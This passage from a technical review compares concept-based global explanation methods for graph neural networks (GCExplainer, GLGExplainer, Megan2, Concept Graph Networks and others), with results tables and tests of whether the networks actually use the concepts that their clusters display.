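| House-Colour | 99.60 | 50.40 | 97.90 | 98.30 |
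| Mutagenicity | 80.53 | 56.63 | 72.81 | 76.70 |
| Reddit-Binary | 91.23 | 59.44 | 86.54 | 88.64 |

The text of the paper gives the 97.60% as the result for Grid-House, but the paper's own table lists it under Grid.

Half of the graphs in Grid contain a grid, so guessing is right 50% of the time. Giving a decision tree the concept of every subgraph raises this only to 61.6%, and on House-Colour it doesn't help. Magister and colleagues call the set of subgraph concepts complete because accuracy rises to 97.6% when the tree also receives the importance scores. But the SCN computes its prediction from those scores, so they nearly determine the answer. The graph-level concepts, which encode the importance scores in simplified form, reach 93.55% without any subgraph concepts.

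If the importance score depended only on the subgraph's concept, adding the score would give the tree no new information. The rise from 61.6% to 97.6% therefore suggests that subgraphs with the same concept often get different scores. The network probably detects the grid from details of the subgraph vectors that the concepts don't capture, so a user who looks only at the concepts misses most of what determines the prediction.

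The importance scores are also hard to interpret. In one House-Colour graph, the subgraph with the decisive green house had the lowest score, 0.03. Magister and colleagues explain that nothing in training makes a high score mean "important", which they count as a drawback. Yet in a Reddit-Binary thread, they read higher scores for the sparsely linked parts as a sign that the network focuses on them. Given the House-Colour example, this reading needs to be checked against the last layers, which determine how each score affects the label.

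*Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by predicting the label from concept scores with a single linear layer. The sign and size of each weight show how a concept contributes to a class. Unlike the SCN, which finds its own concepts, this design needs a list of them in advance.

The SCN's subgraphs are most useful as pictures. In Grid, they show the planted grid, and in STARS they separate the stars from the base graph. In a Grid-House example, the grid and the house share a subgraph even though they aren't connected, perhaps because $K=4$ was too small. Membership was less clear on real data. Among nodes with more than an equal share of a subgraph, the average share was at least 0.89 on the artificial datasets, but 0.68 on Mutagenicity and 0.51 on Reddit-Binary.

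### Clustering local explanations

Another way to go beyond single nodes is to cluster the parts of graphs that a local method has marked as important. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) does this with GLGExplainer, which explains an already trained network.

GLGExplainer first runs PGExplainer, a local method that scores the edges of each graph, and deletes the edges with low scores. This leaves one or more connected pieces per graph. A second, small GNN turns each piece into a vector, and GLGExplainer assigns it to the nearest of $m$ prototypes. A prototype is a point in the hidden space, much like a centroid, but training adjusts it together with the rest of GLGExplainer. A Logic Explained Network then learns to reproduce the original GNN's predictions from a list of the prototypes that occur in each graph. This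 is the kind of rule-producing classifier used in the breast tissue study, and its output is a logical formula.

Azzolin and colleagues tested this on BAMultiShapes, a set of 1,000 artificial graphs to which they attached house, grid and wheel motifs. Graphs with exactly two of the three motifs belong to class 1, and all others to class 0. Counting nodes could not express this rule, but formulas such as "house and grid, but no wheel" can. With six prototypes, their method, GLGExplainer, matched 96% of the GNN's predictions on test graphs.

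The formula's one apparent mistake was putting graphs with all three motifs in class 1. Azzolin and colleagues checked the GNN and found that it misclassified every such graph in the training data, so the formula had correctly reproduced the network's error. GCExplainer's completeness score, which uses the true labels, would have penalised the formula for matching that error.

On Mutagenicity, GLGExplainer used only two prototypes, NO₂ and "others", and its rule was that a molecule with NO₂ is mutagenic. This matched 81% of the GNN's predictions, so the network must also use something the rule leaves out. The discovery of NO₂ also partly relied on prior knowledge, because Azzolin and colleagues decided which edges to keep using the threshold at which PGExplainer best recovered the motifs they already expected. For their other datasets, they used a method that doesn't need such knowledge.

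GLGExplainer relies on local explanations from PGExplainer, so if PGExplainer misses the relevant part of a graph, no later step can restore it. When Armgaan and colleagues adapted GLGExplainer to node classification, they found it brittle on noisy or irregular graphs.

### Do the pictures match the formula?

A formula can have high fidelity even if the pictures that illustrate it are useless. GLGExplainer uses a second GNN to classify a piece as "house", but the reader sees only a representative drawing. *LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) criticises rule-based methods, including GLGExplainer, for measuring fidelity before the formula is turned into pictures. Its main example is GraphTrail, another method that produces formulas. GraphTrail's reported fidelity on Mutagenicity was 66%, but none of the subgraphs in its final explanation was chemically valid or occurred in the dataset.

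Geng and colleagues propose measuring fidelity on the final explanation the user receives. Instead of using k-means, their method, LogicXGNN, groups two nodes together if their receptive fields have the same shape, according to a Weisfeiler-Leman test, and the same few activation values exceed their thresholds. A decision tree selects the values and thresholds that best reproduce the GNN's predictions from the pooled vectors. Each group defines a pattern, which a graph has if at least one of its nodes belongs to that group. A second decision tree builds the rules from these patterns.

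In a small example with one message-passing layer, LogicXGNN produces the rule that a graph belongs to class 1 if at least one node has exactly two links. On the measure used in the LogicXGNN paper, the method beat existing ones by more than 20% on average. It depends on shapes that recur exactly, so it suits molecules better than a graph like BA-Shapes, where random links make many neighbourhoods unique.

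### Clustering masked subgraphs

In April 2024, Teufel and Friederich (2024), in *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning*, presented Megan2, a network that produces its own local explanations. It has several channels, for example one for evidence that raises the predicted value and one for evidence that lowers it. In each channel, every node gets an importance between 0 and 1, and the network adds up the node activations weighted by these numbers:

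$$h^{(k)}=\sum_i V_{ik}\,h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation of node $i$ and $V_{ik}$ is its importance in channel $k$. Unimportant nodes contribute little, so the sum mostly describes the highlighted subgraph.

Without further training, these vectors would group graphs by their predicted label instead of their structure. Teufel and Friederich therefore add a contrastive training objective, which pulls together the vectors for two slightly altered versions of the same highlighted subgraph and pushes apart those for different graphs. They then cluster the vectors with HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm that finds the number of clusters itself. For each cluster, they report how much the prediction changes, on average, when the network leaves out the corresponding channel. This measure ties a concept to the prediction more directly than counting nodes does.

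One test of whether node clusters can explain whole-graph predictions used RbMotifs, a set of 10,000 coloured graphs in which each planted motif adds a fixed amount to the target value. The estimated contribution was −1.1 for a triangle, which adds −1, and −2 for a star, which adds −2. Graphs with both motifs formed a separate cluster with a contribution of −3.

On BA2Motifs, where each graph contains either a house or a ring of five, Megan2 classified every test graph correctly but produced 14 clusters for the two motifs. Clusters for the same motif differed only in how it was attached to the rest of the graph. Message passing mixes in information about surrounding nodes before the network applies the importance values, so the vectors still contain some of that information. This can be useful in chemistry. On a dataset of water solubility, Megan2 separated amine groups on carbon chains from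 those on aromatic rings, and the two may affect solubility differently.

For mutagenicity, Megan2 found NO₂, fused carbon rings, aromatic amines, azides and epoxides, all of which chemists had already linked to mutations. It also found groups that chemists describe as detoxifying, such as CF₃. Haloalkenes appeared as evidence for both classes. Teufel and Friederich suspect that this comes from Megan2's assumption that each motif always pushes the prediction in the same direction.

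The researchers conclude that Megan2 gives more detailed explanations than GCExplainer and GLGExplainer. However, they took the other two methods' explanations from earlier papers, which used different networks and a smaller set of molecules. Megan2 may have found more groups because its network had learned more of them.

### What each method needs

| Method | What it clusters | What the user needs | Connection to the prediction |
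|---|---|---|---|
| GCExplainer with counts | nodes | any trained GNN | none beyond frequency |
| SCN | nodes, subgraphs and graphs | a new network, a choice of $K$ | the network predicts from the subgraphs' scores |
| GLGExplainer | local explanations | a trained GNN and a good local explainer | a formula tested against the GNN's predictions |
| Megan2 | highlighted subgraphs | a new network and a large dataset | change in the prediction without the channel |

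A chemist who already uses a trained GNN can't explain it with the SCN or Megan2, because each explains only its own predictions. GLGExplainer is better for checking a rule about whole molecules, if the local explanations are sound. GCExplainer needs less preparation and covers atoms that a local method would discard, so it can suggest patterns to look for. The chemist could then test whether one of those patterns affected a particular prediction by leaving the cluster's atoms out of the pooling step and rerunning the last layer.

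## Does the model use the concepts that the clusters show?

If a chemist leaves a cluster's atoms out of the pooling step and the prediction changes, the network's output depends on those atoms. Even clear drawings of the cluster can't show this. The claim that a network "has learned" a concept can mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The activations encode the pattern | Nodes with the pattern share a cluster |
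| The pattern predicts the label | The clusters have high completeness |
| The network's output depends on the pattern | Changing the pattern changes the output |

The first two can hold without the third. Suppose a network labels atoms as reactive or unreactive and stores two numbers for each. The first number is 1 if the atom is bonded to oxygen and 0 otherwise. The second is 5 if the atom is in a ring and 0 otherwise. The last layer ignores the second number and predicts "reactive" whenever the first is above 0.5.

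With $k=2$, k-means separates ring atoms from the rest because that difference is larger. If 90 of 100 ring atoms are reactive and 90 of 100 other atoms are not, the clusters have a completeness of 90%. Yet we could set the second number in every activation to 0 without changing any prediction.

### Patterns unrelated to the label

Kazhdan and colleagues created a similar situation on purpose. They generated 1,000 random graphs, half of them blue (class 0) and half red (class 1). In a random 15% of each class, they coloured one node purple. They then drew another random 15% of each class and attached a square to those graphs. Neither addition helps predict the label.

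They trained a GCN that reached 99% accuracy and ran GCExplainer with four clusters. All four patterns matched a cluster with precision above 70%, by the alignment score described earlier. This result is strong for squares and purple nodes, which each occur in only 15% of the graphs, but weaker for the other two colours, which each cover half.

The method can find concepts that the task doesn't require, which Kazhdan and colleagues present as an advantage. It also means that a clear cluster isn't evidence that the model uses the concept. Colour alone determines the label, and the network was almost always right, so the squares can have changed very few of its predictions.

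The researchers also trained a simple classifier to detect each pattern from the last layer's activations. It was less successful for squares and purple nodes than for the colours. Kazhdan and colleagues attribute this to the network not needing to keep irrelevant information. Rarity could also explain it, because a single purple node barely changes the average over a whole graph.

The clusters in this experiment contained whole graphs, so the result doesn't directly apply to GCExplainer's usual clusters of nodes. Clustering nodes would probably isolate the purple nodes even more easily, since no averaging would dilute their colour.

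### Replacing activations with centroids

One test of the third claim needs only the trained network and its clusters. It is a deduction from how the networks work, not a published result. In the ordinary GNNs that Magister and colleagues trained for GCExplainer in 2022, a linear layer follows the last message-passing layer. It turns each activation $h_i$ into one score per class, called a logit, and the highest logit determines the prediction. If the layer has weights $W$ and offset $b$, the average logits of cluster $C_j$ are

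$$\frac{1}{|C_j|}\sum_{i\in C_j}(Wh_i+b)=W\mu_j+b$$

The right-hand side is the layer's output for the centroid $\mu_j$. We can therefore replace every activation with the centroid of its cluster, rerun the last layer and count how many predictions stay the same. The result is a fidelity score, unlike completeness.

An average can misrepresent a cluster. Suppose the first of two classes has a logit 1 higher than the second's at three nodes and 5 lower at a fourth. The average difference is −0.5, so the centroid gets the second class, which matches the network's prediction at only one of the four nodes. A decision tree would pick the majority class and match three. A low score can therefore arise either because the cluster mixes nodes that the network treats differently or because a few extreme nodes dominate its centroid.

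The equation also holds only if there is no nonlinear step between the clustered activations and the linear layer. For example, if two nodes have activations −1 and 1, replacing negative numbers with zero and then averaging gives 0.5, while averaging first gives 0. A user who recorded the activations before such a step can still pass the centroids through it and the linear layer, but the result is no longer the cluster's average logits.

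For BA-Community, we can estimate the score from the published figures. After the replacement, all nodes in a cluster get the same prediction, so the share of correct predictions can't exceed the completeness, which is about 68%. The network is wrong on at most 4.8% of the test nodes. The predictions before and after the replacement can match only where both are right or both are wrong, so at most about 73% would stay the same.

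The same approach can test a single distinction, such as that between the near and far sides of a house in BA-Shapes. We could replace the activation of every node in the two clusters with their joint centroid and rerun the last layer. If every node keeps its predicted label, the last layer doesn't need the distinction, although an earlier layer might.

For whole graphs and mean pooling, the replacement gives the logits

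$$b+\sum_j p_j\,W\mu_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the graph's nodes in cluster $j$. Each cluster's contribution is its share multiplied by its effect, which would correct the main flaw of explaining a graph by its largest clusters. With maximum pooling, which GCExplainer's networks use, the sum doesn't apply. Centroids also smooth away the extreme values that maximum pooling selects, so many predictions might change even if the clusters are good.

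These tests show whether the output depends on the activations that the clusters summarise, but not whether a person has named the clusters correctly. The same is true of MacMillan and Ouellette's experiment on GraphCast, in which they rescaled one feature during a forecast.

### Editing the graph

To test a cluster's name, we have to change the structure that the name describes. For example, a user who reads a cluster as "bottom of a house" could delete the roof, run the network again, assign the new activation to the nearest existing centroid, and see whether the cluster and the prediction change.

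| Cluster | Prediction | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| changes | changes | the network may use the pattern |
| changes | stays | the activations encode the pattern, but this prediction doesn't need it |
| stays | changes | the network uses something the clusters miss |
| stays | stays | the name is probably wrong, or another clue makes up for the loss |

A good test of the second row is to move the link to the base graph from one middle node to the other. The bottom nodes should then swap between the near-side and far-side clusters but keep the label "bottom".

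Deleting the roof is less informative than it seems. In a house with no outside links, it leaves a ring of four nodes with identical surroundings, so any standard GNN gives all four the same label. If the network labelled the house correctly before, at least two labels must change, even if the network only counted each node's links.

A better edit keeps the number of links at each node and removes only the shape. Suppose there are two identical houses with no outside links, and each top node is linked to the left and right middle nodes of its own house. We swap the top nodes' right-hand links, so that each top is linked to the left middle node of its own house and the right middle node of the other. The roofs are no longer triangles, but every top still has two middle nodes as neighbours, and every middle node still has a top, a middle and a bottom node. The computation trees are unchanged,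 so a standard GNN computes exactly the same activations.

The top nodes therefore stay in the cluster that a person would call "top of a house", although no house is left. With a display radius of 2, the drawing around a top node shows seven nodes and no closed loop. This too is a deduction, but it needs no experiment. In BA-Shapes every house is attached to the base graph, so a user would choose two houses with similar attachments and expect similar, not identical, activations.

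### Edits that produce strange graphs

An edit can change a prediction only because the edited graph is unlike anything in the training data. Deleting one atom from a molecule may leave a structure that cannot exist, and the network's prediction for that structure is weak evidence of how it treats real molecules. An edit of the same size elsewhere in the graph is a useful control. Edits that produce plausible graphs, such as replacing an NO₂ group with a hydrogen atom, are better still.

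Zheng, He and Li (2026), in *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, turned images of handwritten digits into graphs of pixels and looked for edits that would make a network classify a 0 as a 1. Their adapted version of GNNExplainer found such edits for 98% of the zeros, but in the examples they show, the edited graphs were scattered pixels that resembled neither digit.

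The GCSGNN network learns a few edits to share among all graphs. Each edit overwrites a few numbers in a graph's hidden vector. A decoder turns the new vector back into a graph, and the complete network classifies that graph again. The last step matters because a changed vector may not correspond to any graph. In graphs of the digit 0, the edits added a vertical stroke and removed part of the loop.

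On the 188 molecules of MUTAG, at least one of the shared edits changed the prediction for 99.8% of the molecules in the starting class. But the edits were large. The original and edited graphs differed by 14.2 on average, counting changes to atoms, bonds and links, in molecules of about 18 atoms. Neither score measures whether the edited molecule could exist. Zheng and colleagues also trained the edits together with the network, so their method, unlike GCExplainer, can't be applied to an existing GNN.

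### What counts as a faithful explanation

The choice of edits to the graph can also determine which explanation scores best. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation sufficient if the output stays the same when the rest of the graph changes, necessary if the output changes when the explanation does, and faithful if it is both. Existing scores use different edits. In a comparison of two networks, one scored higher for sufficiency under one set of edits (81 against 78) but lower under another (82 against 84).

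Common scores for necessity also fail to penalise explanations that include irrelevant parts of the graph. Suppose a network with one layer classifies the first node in a long row. The second node is the only other node that can affect the result. An explanation containing only the first link gets the same score as one containing the entire row, because deleting either cuts off the first node. A GCExplainer drawing would benefit in the same way, since deleting a complete neighbourhood also deletes whichever part of it mattered.

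Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of links instead, so that irrelevant links in an explanation reduce the effect of the deletion. In one test, their score fell from 54 to 34 when explanations grew from the top 30% of a graph to the top 90%, while an existing score rose from 18 to 21.

They also prove that a perfectly faithful explanation can be useless. In a GNN that never maps different inputs to the same output, every node in the receptive field affects the result at least a little. The only perfectly faithful explanation is then the entire receptive field, which doesn't show which part was important. A drawing whose radius equals the number of layers comes close to this case.

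### Building the clusters into the network

If a network has to make its predictions from its clusters, the output depends on them by design. This is the idea behind the module that Magister and colleagues called the Concept Encoder Module in their 2022 preprint and later renamed the Concept Distillation Module. A GNN that contains it is a Concept Graph Network. It works as follows:

1. The message-passing layers compute an activation $h_i$ with $m$ numbers for each node.
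2. A softmax makes the numbers positive and scales them to add up to one. Dividing by the largest then gives a fuzzy code $q_i$, whose largest number is 1.
3. Every number in the fuzzy code that is at least 0.5 becomes 1, and the others become 0. Nodes with the same string of ones and zeros form a cluster.
4. A Logic Explained Network, the rule-producing classifier mentioned earlier, predicts the label from the fuzzy code. For a whole graph, it uses the average of the nodes' fuzzy codes.

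If we take "the largest" to mean the largest at that node, and ignore a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the first two steps simplify to

$$q_{iu}=\exp\left(h_{iu}-\max_v h_{iv}\right)$$

A number therefore becomes 1 if it is within $\ln 2\approx0.69$ of the node's largest number. The activation (−1.2, 2.3) has the fuzzy code (0.03, 1) and belongs to cluster 01, while (2.2, 1.8) has the fuzzy code (1, 0.67) and belongs to cluster 11. The preprint uses the same two activations as an example but stops after the softmax, which puts the second one in cluster 10.

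Ten numbers per node give 1,023 possible codes. The user sets this upper limit, and training determines how many codes the network uses. Because clustering is now part of the network, training can also adjust the activations to form clearer groups, which k-means on a finished network cannot do.

Magister and colleagues compared these networks with ordinary GNNs of the same size, explained by GCExplainer. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary GNNs on most datasets and about 8 percentage points more accurate on Tree-Cycles. Their completeness was up to about 12 points higher on BA-Shapes, BA-Community, Tree-Grid and Mutagenicity. It was lower only on Reddit-Binary, which the researchers attributed to a single bad run. On the artificial datasets, the rules were at least 90% accurate and had fewer than three terms on average.

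The completeness comparison favours the Concept Graph Network, because GCExplainer was limited to 10 or 30 clusters and the Concept Graph Network could form many more. Some of its clusters contained a single node, and for these the display fills the remaining places with greyed-out nodes from other clusters.

The classifier uses the fuzzy codes rather than the clusters themselves, so two nodes with the codes (1, 0.51) and (1, 0.99) belong to the same cluster but can get different predictions. A user could check how much this matters by giving the classifier the ones and zeros instead and counting the predictions that change, which is the built-in counterpart of the centroid test.

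### Correcting concepts by hand

Moving a node to another cluster in GCExplainer has no effect on the network. In a Concept Graph Network, however, a person can overwrite a node's code and the classifier will make a new prediction. Magister and colleagues give the example of a misclassified node with the code for "grid node". An expert looks at its neighbourhood, sees a ring and replaces the code with that for "circle node".

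Such corrections raised test accuracy to 100% on BA-Shapes and BA-Grid. Accuracy on BA-Community improved more gradually. On the two real datasets, accuracy rose by up to about 10 points with fewer than ten interventions. If the test set was a fifth of Mutagenicity, as in 2021, it had about 870 molecules. Correcting ten of them one at a time could then add little more than a point. Each intervention must therefore have changed many graphs at once, perhaps by correcting a whole cluster.

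The experiment confirms that the output depends on the codes, but it is weaker evidence that the codes' names are right. Replacing a node's code with one that is common among nodes of the correct class will usually fix the prediction, whatever the two codes are called.

### Built-in patterns that hardly matter one by one

Some networks with built-in patterns respond less clearly when someone changes those patterns. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested ProtGNN and PGIB, two networks that learn prototypes, or typical patterns, for each class. They masked the half of the prototypes whose weights differed most between classes and measured how far the predicted probability of the correct class fell. They did the same with the subgraphs in their own network, GraphOracle.

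| Fall in percentage points | MUTAG | Mutagenicity | BACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtGNN | 3.89 | 0.01 | 12.75 |
| PGIB | −0.34 | 4.10 | 5.52 |
| GraphOracle | 32.80 | 20.91 | 26.22 |

BACE is another set of molecules. Liu and colleagues conclude that the prototypes of the first two networks are not faithful explanations. Their reason for PGIB is convincing. Its classifier also receives a vector from the individual graph, so it can work largely without the prototypes.

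The prototypes in ProtGNN's Mutagenicity result may be redundant rather than unused. Keeping only the masked half and removing the rest lowered the probability by just 0.09 points, so either half seems to be enough for the prediction. Clusters of nodes could also be redundant. Removing one might change nothing because another carries the same information, so it is worth removing similar clusters together.

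### Concepts after every layer

A Concept Graph Network forms its concepts after message passing has finished, so they don't show how the network arrived at them. In April 2026, Magister and Liò introduced the Concept Graph Convolution (CGC), a message-passing layer that produces concepts each time it runs. Each node has a raw vector $u_i$ and a fuzzy code $q_i$. The layer multiplies both by the same weights $W$ and mixes them:

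$$h_i=(1-\eta)\,u_iW+\eta\,q_iW$$

It then adds up the mixed vectors of the node and its neighbours, giving the link between nodes $i$ and $j$ the weight

$$w_{ij}=(1-\gamma)\,\tilde A_{ij}+\gamma\,\alpha_{ij}$$

Here $\tilde A_{ij}$ is the fixed weight of an ordinary GCN, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is an attention weight computed from the two nodes' codes. A softmax step like the one above turns the sum into the next code. The network learns $\eta$ and $\gamma$, and training pushes both towards 0.8 to encourage the network to use concepts. A "pure" version drops the raw vectors, so only codes pass from layer to layer.

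The table gives averages over five training runs. Completeness refers to the last layer.

| Dataset | Accuracy: CGC | Pure CGC | GCN | Completeness: CGC | Pure CGC | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 98.9 | 98.7 | 96.9 | 96.7 | 84.6 | 95.3 |
| BA-Community | 69.6 | 82.7 | 70.6 | 67.2 | 74.2 | 61.0 |
| Tree-Cycles | 97.7 | 97.0 | 84.6 | 92.3 | 95.7 | 77.5 |
| Mutagenicity | 77.4 | 77.7 | 75.6 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 72.5 |
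| Reddit-Binary | 87.6 | 84.8 | 73.0 | 84.5 | 80.9 | 79.6 |

Magister and Liò conclude that the layer avoids a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But the GCN in the table is a weak baseline, because they added a concept step to it too. The ordinary GCNs in the 2021 GCExplainer experiments reached at least 95% on BA-Community and 87% on Mutagenicity. Those networks had different settings, so the comparison is rough, but concept steps may still reduce accuracy.

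Having concepts at every layer lets a user see how they change as the receptive field grows. In STARS, a first-layer concept consists of nodes with exactly two neighbours. In the second layer, some of these nodes belong to a narrower concept, which consists of nodes attached to the same two stars. Completeness rises from layer to layer on the node classification tasks but falls slightly on Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary.

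More layers and more training don't always give better concepts. On BA-Shapes, accuracy was highest with five layers, but completeness was highest with three, where accuracy was only half a point lower. On Tree-Cycles, the completeness of the first layer fell sharply after about 1,500 rounds of training, while accuracy was still rising.

The learned values of $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are only a rough guide to how far the network relies on its concepts. Despite the push towards 0.8, $\eta$ stayed below 0.5 on four of the five node classification tasks, so the raw vectors had the larger weight. But a vector with large entries can dominate the mix even if its weight is small. The pure version has no raw vectors, but its fuzzy codes can still carry details that the ones and zeros leave out.

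The attention weights should be interpreted with similar caution. For a bottom node in BA-Shapes, attention hardly affected the result because $\gamma$ was 0.10, and all three neighbours had the same code. Yet the second pure layer gave sensible-looking weights of 0.48 and 0.34 to the two neighbours in the house and 0.18 to the one in the base graph. Magister and Liò also point to research on language tasks in which different attention weights led to the same prediction.

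### When the network uses a code but the name is wrong

A graph neural network's prediction can depend entirely on a built-in explanation that reveals nothing about how the network made the prediction. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) proves this for several GNNs in which one part selects a subgraph as the explanation and another predicts the label from it. In the paper's example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node, and the task is to say whether there are more blue nodes than red ones.

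The first part of the network can count the colours, then select the violet node if blue is more common and the green node otherwise. The second part only has to check which node it received. The network is then always right, but its explanation is always a node that occurs in every graph and has nothing to do with the task.

Azzolin and colleagues deliberately trained three networks to give misleading explanations, for example by selecting punctuation marks in sentences. The networks' accuracy hardly fell, and existing tests often missed these explanations. A test that replaces the rest of the graph with part of another graph rejected 99% of them on molecules but at most 3% on the red and blue graphs. Their own test, which tries many kinds of change, rejected at least 94% on molecules and about 48% on the red and blue graphs. They also found that misleading explanations can arise without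 deliberate training.

The proof does not cover Concept Graph Networks, but the same thing could happen there. The message-passing layers could compute the label from any clue and then set the code to 10 for one class and 01 for the other. Completeness would equal accuracy, and overwriting the code would reverse the prediction. A person would still name each code after whatever its drawings had in common, which might be a ring that the network never needed.

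Even a code that reflects a node's surroundings can have a name that is too specific. If someone swapped links between the roofs of two houses, Concept Graph Networks built from standard message-passing layers would keep the code for "top of a house", because the nodes' activations would not change. The classifier would still use that code to predict "top" for nodes that no longer belong to a house.
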